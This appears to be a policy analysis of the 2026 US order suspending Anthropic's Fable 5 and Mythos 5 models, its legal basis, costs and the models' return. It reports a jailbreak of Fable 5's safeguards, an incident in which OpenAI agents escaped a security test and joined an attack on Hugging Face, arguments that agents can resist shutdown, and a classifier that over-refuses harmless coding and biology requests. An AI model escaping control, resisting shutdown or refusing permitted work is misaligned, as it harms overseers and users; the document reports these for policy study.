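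The second provision fits the order awkwardly, because it concerns particular countries and Lutnick applied it to Canadians and Britons too. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, he also did not explain which military intelligence uses the models would support. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis to fears about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

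Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter of 18 June whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, because "is informed" letters do not go through the process for licences (S&P Global, 2026). His answer addressed the letter as a form of notice, but not whether Lutnick also had to follow the act's own procedure before treating two models as an emerging technology.

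### Whether using a model counts as an export

When a customer in Toronto used Fable 5, they sent and received text while the weights stayed on a server. The directive's legality depends largely on whether Anthropic "exported" anything in that exchange.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought export law could apply most easily to the weights, which are the technology itself. But a rule about weights would affect only the employees who handle them. He thought the law might also cover the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, and an answer that helped someone carry out a cyberattack might qualify. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that Lutnick's letter names the models, not their answers, and does not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to develop.

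Past practice is against the government on the remaining question, whether remote access is itself an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access under export control. Congress would have little reason to consider such a bill if BIS already had that power.

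The government could answer that access gives away part of the technology, because a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can, with effort, reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. If sharing a program with a foreigner is not an export despite that risk, it is hard to see why giving a foreigner access to a model should be one because the model might be copied.

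Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who commented after its publication were more doubtful. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", and the Harvard Law Review essay calls the letter's legal backing novel and uncertain. The essay also considers whether the Treasury could have used its sanctions powers instead, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. It finds that legal basis even weaker, because the statute behind those powers protects "informational materials".

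Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and called the model integral to its platform. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that the company dropped the case once the model was back, so the court never ruled on whether the government had the authority it used.

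### The dispute over the danger

The administration argued that only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model with exceptional hacking abilities, and that someone trustworthy had found a way past them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. Another official said no other model on the market posed the same risk, because none matched Mythos's abilities.

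An official gave a further reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. This reason would have applied even if Anthropic had fixed the bypass immediately. Semafor reported that the government also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had. Anthropic said officials had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

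Anthropic thought the government had misjudged the Amazon report. Officials had given the company only verbal evidence. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis for the order, Anthropic concluded that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same results. Its later tests found that weaker models could too, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet prevent all jailbreaks, and that withdrawing models over narrow faults would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

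The two sides were partly considering different questions, since Anthropic was assessing what people had gained from this bypass, while officials could reasonably worry about what the next one might let people do. Anthropic itself expected that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. But officials could have raised that worry before 9 June, and if Anthropic's source is right, they approved the release instead. The Amazon report would justify a change of mind if it showed that the safeguards were weaker than the government's own testers had thought.

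The public cannot check whether it did. Kessler told the committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks, and referred questions about the analysis to another part of the Commerce Department. Both sides also had reasons to present the facts selectively. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the administration was fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's ban.

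In its statement that evening, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recounts that Amodei had called for mandatory testing of models by qualified outsiders two days before the order. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. The order fell far short of these proposals because it came in a private letter, with no published evidence or standard for lifting the control.

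Officials could reply that no such process existed. Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary scheme for developers to share new models with the government before release. The Just Security analysis similarly suggests that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department may have had nothing to use except one-off private directives. That explains why Lutnick used export law, but not why the government kept its reasons from the public.

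### Compliance without resistance

Anthropic was already suing the government over the Pentagon's ban, but it obeyed this order the same evening and sent technical staff to Washington to negotiate. The order shows that the government can make a US developer withdraw a model it wants to keep selling by sending a letter that threatens penalties, without a judge or a new law. But because Anthropic complied so quickly, the government got the model offline without having to defend its authority.

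Officials also did not have to overcome a refusal. Anthropic's engineers disabled the model, and AWS cut off its customers' access at Anthropic's request. If a developer refused, officials would have to seek penalties or a court order, or turn to the cloud companies that run its models. They might succeed, but the events of 12 June provide no evidence of how long that would take. Anthropic also kept the weights, so the order did not reduce the risk of someone stealing them.

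The order reached users worldwide because Anthropic is an American company. According to Al Carns, a British member of parliament, it removed Fable 5 from British hospitals, companies and research groups that had begun using it. Another country could not expect the same result from a letter to Anthropic. Italy had been able to remove ChatGPT only from Italy.

The order may also make developers more willing to cooperate without being ordered to. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignore the executive order's voluntary scheme. A developer that then delays or withdraws a model might describe the decision as its own, even if the threat influenced it.

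The directive did not forbid Americans in the United States to use Fable 5, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from everyone else. A developer that had already verified its users could have obeyed the same letter and kept the model running for these Americans. To withdraw a model from its own citizens as well, the US government would need a power other than the one Lutnick used.

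## What the Fable 5 suspension cost and how it ended

Fable 5 was offline from the evening of Friday 12 June 2026 until Wednesday 1 July, about six times as long as it had been on sale. Customers had no warning, but they could switch to Anthropic's other models, and the measurable damage was small. The order had larger effects on how foreign customers saw American suppliers and on what Anthropic agreed to do before releasing future models.

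### What customers lost

People who were using Fable 5 when it was suspended had to finish their work with another model or stop. Anthropic's error message directed them to Opus 4.8. In *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell*, Gartner, which advises company executives, recommended that companies decide task by task whether to accept that substitute, pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour, and expect to return some tasks to people. Gartner also urged them to check their contracts, few of which anticipated a government suspending a model.

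Gartner thought the immediate impact was limited because the model had been live for only three days. A careful company could hardly have come to depend on it so quickly. Three days into its switch, the invented insurer that needed 11 weeks to change models would still have been listing the programs it had to change. *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* (Willing, 2026) quotes Al Carns describing trials rather than dependence. He said that British researchers were "studying" Fable 5, companies were "testing" it and hospitals were "piloting" it.

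Some software suppliers, such as GitHub and Legion LegalTech, had already built Fable 5 into their products. But no affected customer appears to have published a figure for its losses.

Security teams had the clearest complaint, because they wanted the model for the same skill that worried the government. In an open letter on 14 June, security leaders asked Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. They said it had taken the best tools away from people who defend networks. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* counted 42 signatures, including people from Adobe, Nvidia, Zoom and the security company Sophos. By 16 June, Fortune (2026) counted more than 125.

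They also argued, as SC Media reported, that models of this class were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. These two arguments are in tension, because defenders had lost little if other models were nearly as good, and if they had lost a great deal, Fable 5 had an ability that attackers would want too. Chris Wysopal, a signatory and cofounder of the security company Veracode, acknowledged to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, that removing the models hurt attackers and defenders alike.

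### Programmers who went back to Opus 4.8

The best evidence about lost output comes from GitHub. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, treated the suspension as a natural experiment, much as economists had done with Italy's block on ChatGPT. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming the model that helped with a change. Hua used these lines to find 297 developers who used Fable 5 during its first three days and 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The study then compared the share of each group's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that were accepted and merged within a week.

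During those three days, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests named Fable 5, and during the suspension 74.6% named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model on SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real programming problems, where it solves 69.2% of the tasks and Fable 5 solves 80.0%. But access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by only an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3).

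The developers did not slow down either. They opened an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. These figures include work done without Claude, so they would include the output of anyone who had switched to a competitor.

Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tools jobs that the older model can already do. The merge rate also left little room for a difference to appear, because even before Fable 5's release, 92.7% of the group's pull requests were merged within a week. In a sample of 2,019 requests, authors merged 95% themselves, so a merge shows that the programmer was satisfied, but not that the code was good or quick to write.

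Hua also excluded the weekend after the removal, since pull requests opened then might have contained code written with Fable 5. The exclusion makes sense for comparing two models, but it leaves out the hours when people were most likely to have lost work.

For some office work, users may have lost nothing by falling back to an older model. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on open-ended business cases, and Fable 5 scored 88.0%, against 88.4% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Neither study shows what would have happened if the order had covered every Claude model, because many of these users would also have had to change supplier.

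### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic kept customers who moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, but it earned half as much from them for the same amount of output text. It charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable 5 and $25 for its Opus models. How much revenue it lost this way is unclear.

In its autumn prospectus for selling shares to the public, Anthropic presented the suspension mainly as a sign of future risk. It told investors that similar actions could happen again and could cause "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Its warning of "material revenue losses" referred to the February ban on federal use and the Pentagon's designation. A prospectus lists whatever might hurt a company, partly to protect it from shareholder lawsuits, so neither warning is evidence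 that the harm occurred.

Anthropic filed the public version of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Its revenue growth had slowed to a little under 50% in the third quarter. The suspension is an unlikely cause, since it fell almost entirely in the second quarter, which ended on 30 June. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) instead attributes the slowdown to models that customers disliked, strong competition from OpenAI, concerns about Fable 5's data retention and possibly a seasonal lull.

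FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares one forecaster's predictions from before and after the order. The central forecast for annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The chance that Anthropic would sell shares before 21 May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the low end of the forecast range for its value 90 days after listing fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, the low end rose to about $720 billion. These figures are judgements, not market prices. Anthropic went ahead with the sale and priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than FutureSearch's central forecast.

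### Dependence on American suppliers

Customers outside the United States had lost a product because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. Nadia Kadhim, who runs the European AI research non-profit Aithos, told Willing that hospitals, banks and energy providers could lose necessary services "at the whim of the American government", without proper notice or a right of appeal. The British MP Tom Tugendhat thought governments would inevitably restrict a technology that shapes warfare, and he did not see the order as a mistake or a misunderstanding.

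David Linthicum, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might drift towards models from their own countries. He said China has such models but Europe has no real equivalent, so European customers had few alternatives even though they had a reason to leave. He made these predictions in the first days of the suspension, and they do not show that many customers left. If customers did move to models that Washington cannot switch off, the next similar order would affect fewer people.

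Switching to another American developer offered only partial protection. The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report, notes that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first served only a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

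### Whom people blamed

Most of the organised protest targeted the government. The security leaders addressed their letter to two officials and published it at freefable.org, and Legion LegalTech sued the United States, not Anthropic. Gartner advised companies to describe the outage to their managers as a government directive rather than a supplier failure.

Anthropic also had critics. David Sacks said the company was responsible for repairing any vulnerability, "big or small", especially after promoting the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon. Linthicum thought Anthropic hurt itself most by getting into the fight. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, by a business commentator at Stratechery, accepted that Fable 5 was probably better than earlier models at exploiting security flaws, and that people can bypass the safeguards on any publicly released model.

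The studies of the GPT-4o protests did not show whether users would blame the developer or the government if a government ordered a model's removal. The government got most of the blame for the Fable 5 suspension, but the critics were mainly executives, politicians and security experts, not people who had lost a companion. Anthropic had also publicly disagreed with the order, and a developer that complied quietly might be blamed more.

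### The staged return

Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that Anthropic's staff met administration officials in Washington on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote to the company that the talks had made "significant progress", and the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of these organisations, including federal agencies.

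The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, while the more restricted public version stayed offline. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access, since a vetted hospital or bank is less likely to misuse a model than an anonymous member of the public. It also gave some of the defenders who had complained access to the tool again.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on its own services the next day, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry followed soon after. Foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to serve its other partners, at home and abroad, but it said it was still coordinating with the government about restoring their access, so the government kept some informal influence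 after the order ended.

Many early users did not return to Fable 5 at once. Between 2 and 15 July, only 26.9% of the pull requests from Hua's group named it, down from 82.3%. Part of this drop arose because Hua chose developers who had tried the model in its first three days, when curiosity was highest. Cost may also have mattered, since Anthropic initially let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 but charged extra for it after 12 July. A stricter safety filter had also made the model less convenient for programming.

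### The new classifier

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Working with the government, Anthropic trained the stricter filter, a classifier, to block this behaviour. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

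The 99% figure applies to one technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would stop a method that nobody has reported yet. Anthropic had also found that Opus 4.8, the fallback model, could identify the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so a person whose request Fable 5 blocked might get similar help from Opus 4.8 unless that model's own safeguards prevented it. This fits Anthropic's position that the technique had exposed only routine security work better than it fits the view that blocking the technique removed a serious danger.

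Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that someone who gets slightly past the filter should reach only low-risk material. It calls this a safety margin, and the margin was already wider for Fable 5 at launch than for any earlier model. Hua notes that one in five Fable 5 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of difficult computing tasks, fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal.

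The new classifier flags harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging even more often than before. Anthropic promised to reduce these errors but did not say how much more often they occurred. Within days of the model's return, users were criticizing Anthropic for restricted coding tasks and blocked questions on basic biology. The inconvenience lasted beyond the 19-day suspension.

### What Anthropic promised the government

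Anthropic made four commitments when it announced Fable 5's return:

- It will give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
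- It will assign staff and computing capacity to joint security research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all leading developers.

Much of this extended the company's existing work with the government, which had included testing models before release for nearly two years. Lutnick described the agreement more broadly in his letter, writing that the company would report malicious activity and cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases", both for the two suspended models and for later ones. Cooperating on releases could give officials a say in when a model comes out, whereas Anthropic's own list commits it only to letting them test the model. Neither version includes a penalty for breaking the agreement, but the Commerce Department could send another letter.

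Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft has four criteria: how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first, because weaker models could do the same things. It might score high on ease of use, since Roytburg reports that the researchers only had to rephrase a question. An agreed scale would have shown more clearly where the two sides disagreed in June, though it would not have settled the dispute by itself.

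### Why the government lifted the order

Lutnick presented the return as a success, saying in a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that officials had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The sequence of events partly supports him. Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily, but after the order it blocked the reported technique and promised closer cooperation. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, describes the commitments as given in exchange for lifting the controls.

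But the repair may not have required a shutdown. Wysopal told Roytburg that the normal response to a jailbreak is to tell the company and let it fix the fault. The two sides disagree about whether officials tried this first. If Sacks is right that they did and Anthropic refused, the order achieved what persuasion had not.

Other evidence also suggests that the order was mistaken about the danger. In Anthropic's tests, even Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had an obvious interest in this account, and the public cannot compare it with the analysis behind the order.

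The terms of the return also count against the order. Lutnick had restricted access by foreigners because foreign military intelligence services might use the models. On 1 July, Fable 5 went back to users around the world, and Anthropic did not announce any nationality checks. The new classifier was aimed at one technique, so it seems doubtful that it dealt with the threat from foreign intelligence services. If it did not, that threat had not justified so broad a restriction. Officials could reply that they had to act before they knew how serious the bypass was, but that would justify a pause of several days more easily than one of nearly three weeks.

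Pressure may have shortened the suspension. The letter from four members of Congress and Legion LegalTech's lawsuit came in the eight days before the government allowed the partial return of Mythos 5, and the lawsuit might have led a court to rule that the Commerce Department lacked the authority it had used. But the talks had started before either event, and the officials involved have not said publicly that protest or the lawsuit influenced them.

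Anthropic was under pressure too. Bove points out that open conflict with the administration, or the threat of another shutdown, could have interfered with the company's plan to sell shares. Both sides therefore had reasons to settle quickly that were unrelated to how dangerous Fable 5 was. The order seems to have worked as leverage, since it brought concessions within three weeks, but there is little public evidence that keeping the model offline made anyone safer.

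## How far voluntary withdrawals predict ordered ones

In June 2026 the Commerce Department's letter led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline in less than five hours, so at least one government can make at least one developer withdraw a leading model. Nobody has tested whether this would work if the developer resisted, the model were long established or the ban lasted many months. Voluntary withdrawals are far more common than ordered ones, but they help answer those questions only where the two are alike.

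| Case | Who decided | Time to remove | Who lost access | Notice and substitute | Evidence of cost | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | OpenAI | About 2 days | ChatGPT users | None; previous version | None reported | Update stayed withdrawn |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI | At once, as GPT-5 arrived | ChatGPT users, but not API customers | None; GPT-5 | Protests; cancellations unknown | Restored to paying users within 5 days |
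| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI | 15 days from announcement | ChatGPT users, but not API customers | 15 days; GPT-5.2 | Protests and distress | Stayed withdrawn |
| Scheduled API retirements | Developers | Usually 2 to 6 months from announcement | Customers of one service | Usually 2 to 6 months; newer model | Testing and rewriting; few independent figures | Stayed withdrawn |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Italian regulator | About 1 day | Users in Italy | None; few rivals | Programmers' output down 6.4% in one study | Restored after 4 weeks, on conditions |
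| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia, 2026 | The two governments | Not published | Users in each country | None; other chatbots | Not measured | Restored after about 3 weeks and 12 days |
| Claude in US agencies, 2026 | President and defence secretary | Days for civilian agencies, about 7 months for the Pentagon | Agencies and defence contractors | Up to 6 months for the Pentagon; rival models | No official estimate | Court blocked the general ban; Pentagon ban stands |
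| Fable 5, June 2026 | Commerce Department | Under 5 hours | Everyone | None; Opus 4.8 | No clear loss of output among programmers | Restored after 19 days |

No developer is known to have deleted a model's weights in any of these cases.

### The argument in steps

Someone who treats the voluntary cases as evidence about orders is reasoning roughly like this:

1. Developers have removed hosted models quickly.
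2. An order requires the same operation.
3. So a developer can carry out an order.

Among voluntary withdrawals, OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 and its removal of GPT-4o that August are the best evidence of how quickly a developer can withdraw a model. The February 2026 retirement and the scheduled API retirements show that removal is routine, but they are weak evidence of speed because the developer picked the date weeks or months ahead.

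The Italian block and the Fable 5 suspension are evidence that an ordered withdrawal requires the same operation as a voluntary one. During the Fable 5 suspension in June, customers' software got the same 404 error that follows an ordinary retirement. These two cases are also direct evidence that deployed AI can be withdrawn. The voluntary cases indicate that neither Anthropic nor Fable 5 was technically unusual, since OpenAI and Google switch off their own models several times a year.

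Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok themselves, so those cases don't show whether a developer can withdraw a model. The Pentagon's copies of Claude are a counterexample to the claim that an ordered withdrawal requires the same operation as a voluntary one. Anthropic could not reach those copies, so an order addressed to Anthropic would have left them running.

The claim also fails when a government wants a model destroyed. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that it is prohibitively difficult to verify that every copy of a trained model is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but a few can run it, so a hidden copy would need little room. Inspectors can check that a hosted model is out of service by sending it requests, but they have no comparable way to check that every copy has been deleted.

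### Developers withdraw what they can afford to lose

A developer withdraws a model voluntarily when it expects to gain more than it loses, so a government needs to order a withdrawal only when the developer expects to lose more. The record of voluntary withdrawals therefore leaves out the cases a government would most want to predict. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a five-day-old update but kept the March version, which it valued. It permanently retired GPT-4o once 0.1% of users were choosing it. The average loss from such withdrawals would greatly underestimate the loss from withdrawing a model that its developer wanted to keep.

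This bias affects the evidence on how disruptive withdrawals are much more than the evidence on how to carry them out. The steps for removing an unpopular model also work on one that its developer wants to keep, as the Fable 5 suspension confirms. The record also includes a disruptive removal because developers can misjudge how users will react. OpenAI expected users to welcome the change in August 2025 but partly reversed it within days.

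Investors may care more about a lasting restriction than a short one. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) points out that the valuations of Anthropic and OpenAI depend on worldwide adoption of their most advanced models. A developer could tolerate three weeks without its best model and still fight hard against a permanent ban.

### A developer may resist, delay or sue

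Anthropic resisted at first. According to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the officials phoned at 1 pm on 12 June with a 90-minute ultimatum. Fable 5's last known answer came nine hours after that call, and nearly half of that time passed before Anthropic received a formal order.

A developer can also go to court, as Anthropic did over the February ban. The digital rights group EFF says a preliminary injunction stopped sanctions that would have cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars, though the Pentagon's second designation stayed in force. The injunction came 27 days after the ban, and at the same pace a ruling on the Fable 5 order would have come on 9 July, eight days after the model returned. Judges can act within days in an emergency, but they might hesitate to overrule a national security claim that fast. Mowshowitz,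 in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought Anthropic would plausibly have won such a case but was in no position to bring it.

The best reply to this objection is that an order can take effect before anyone rules on it, and a company with other matters pending before the government has reasons to obey. A person familiar with the June events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would make this sequence law. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the homeland security secretary to reconsider a shutdown order, but would have to comply in the meantime. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The developer could also ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order.

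The bill's fines, which could reach $20 million for each day of disobedience after notice and a hearing, might not deter the richest developers. FutureSearch's central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue is $93 billion, or about $255 million a day. At that rate, a model that brought in more than about 8% of revenue would earn more each day than the maximum fine. The bill also lets the attorney general sue, and developers would find it harder to treat a judge's order as a business expense.

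Resistance could come from the AI system too. Perez (2026), a law professor, argues in *The Law of Stop* that AI agents differ from trains and chemical plants because a capable agent can work against the mechanism meant to stop it. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security test got out onto the internet, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI identified the agents as its own four days later. A developer can stop an agent that runs on its hosted model by cutting off the model, unless the agent has obtained the weights or moved to another model, but someone must first identify which model the agent is using.

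### Dependence grows with time

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic disabled it, whereas GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI removed it in August 2025. Withdrawing Fable 5 was therefore as weak a test of dependence as withdrawing Meta's short-lived Galactica.

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is also a weak test for businesses, because OpenAI left the API running. The closest case to a sudden removal of an established model from API customers is OpenAI's shutdown of Codex in 2023, at three days' notice. The Pentagon had built Claude into its work over a longer period and needed about seven months to remove it.

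The 451 days, however, probably overstate how much people depended on GPT-4o. Most of its users had never chosen it, and OpenAI moved them to GPT-5 without losing its audience. Businesses replace models often enough that few can rely on one version for years. This gives customers practice in switching, but mostly between models from the same supplier, so they may come to depend less on any single model and more on the supplier.

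A government could limit the damage by acting before customers have built much on a model, but it may not have the evidence by then. O'Brien and colleagues expected some dangers to appear only after release, for example when users connected a model to new tools or when harm built up slowly. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached officials within two days of its launch, but growing emotional reliance on GPT-4o took months to become visible. For such slow harms, officials might not be able to justify an order until removing the model had become disruptive.

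### Substitutes stayed online

None of the cases shows what would happen if a government removed several leading models at once. Customers who lost Fable 5 could use Opus 4.8 or a rival's model. The Pentagon had seven other suppliers to choose from by May. Even Italians, who had fewer alternatives in 2023, could use other products built on OpenAI's models.

A government might want to order several models withdrawn at once if they shared a fault. Anthropic's main defence in June was that other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. An official who believed this and still thought the ability too dangerous for the public would have had to act against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as well. A letter to American companies would not have covered Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model.

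Capacity could then become a problem. Suppose three developers each handle a third of all requests. If one goes offline, the other two need 50% more capacity to serve its customers. If two go offline, the third needs three times its original capacity. It probably couldn't find that many machines in an evening, and many customers would get slow answers or none.

This is less worrying if the order covers only the newest generation. Each developer could then serve an older model on the machines it already has, as Anthropic did. Hua's study of programmers found little loss from going back one generation, which gives some reason to think customers could manage for a few weeks. An order covering every developer would also prevent domestic rivals from winning customers by staying online, a risk that O'Brien and colleagues feared, though foreign developers still could. If the order removed older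 models as well, customers would lose this fallback, and there is no evidence in the record of how they would cope.

### Which limit mattered in each case

Whether a government can withdraw a model depends on four things: whether someone can switch it off, whether the law allows the order, whether customers and the developer can cope without the model, and whether the order can remain in force despite opposition.

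Technical limits hindered selective restrictions more than complete withdrawals. OpenAI's April 2025 rollback took 24 hours because the company wanted to keep ChatGPT stable. X could not make Grok refuse every request to undress someone, so Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the whole service before its filters improved. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone but could not quickly switch it off only for foreigners.

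The law constrained the Italian regulator and the Commerce Department more tightly. The regulator could order OpenAI to stop only within Italy, and a court later overturned its fine. Lutnick used an export rule, but many lawyers doubted that it covered remote access to a model. Perez finds that no American law written for AI gives anyone the power to halt a running system. Perez examined 40 laws, standards and policies in the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully covers coordination, preservation of evidence and restart.

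Perez also had language models from two companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have, the reason nobody did depended on the type of harm. It was mostly a lack of clear legal authority for deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, and mostly a lack of technical means for vehicles, robots and autonomous agents. Chatbots do most of their harm through what they tell people, so the result fits the view that law limits governments more than engineering does. However, the result relies on language models to judge what someone could have done, and a database of harms may miss systems that somebody stopped in time.

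The AI Kill Switch Act would not have authorised the order against Fable 5. Its emergency power applies only after a "covered incident": interference with a shutdown, a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, a loss of control, or unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Amazon's researchers had shown that users could get past a filter, and nobody had reported harm on that scale. A proposal in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, fits the June case better. Congress would create an agency that could restrict a model after an independently validated finding, and the agency's orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines. Under such a law, officials could not have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely without independent confirmation of the evidence.

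Economic limits determined how fast scheduled retirements went. At the Pentagon, the pace depended on both economic limits and security approvals. Civilian agencies moved faster, partly because they could pause work for a few weeks.

Opposition had the most effect on how long a model stayed offline. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 because customers were angry. Most of them had stopped using the model by the time OpenAI retired it in February, and that retirement lasted. The Commerce Department got Fable 5 taken offline without comparable trouble, but a long suspension would have been awkward. Three days after the order, Rozenshtein observed that the government wanted a quick settlement because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American industry. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, later wrote that the episode had angered Europeans while Chinese competitors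 gained ground.

### Making an order cheaper

Customers lose least when they already have a replacement that they know works. O'Brien and colleagues want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on one in advance, whether an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and to put the requirement in their contracts. Opus 4.8 was the replacement in June, and it helped that many customers had been using it a few days earlier. A tested fallback would have helped most at the Pentagon, which was still looking for other suppliers in March. If the department had already approved a second model for its classified networks, it could have started moving work then.

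According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, a government can have a hosted model withdrawn without notice, and customers usually have no contractual remedy. O'Brien and colleagues suggest two additions to contracts: excusing emergency removals from guarantees of uninterrupted service, so that developers aren't under pressure to restore a dangerous model, and agreeing on refund terms in advance. The exceptions in OpenAI's and Microsoft's notice periods are a step toward such terms. With an explicit clause about government orders, Legion LegalTech would have known to keep a backup for Fable 5 ready, and its lawsuit might have been weaker.

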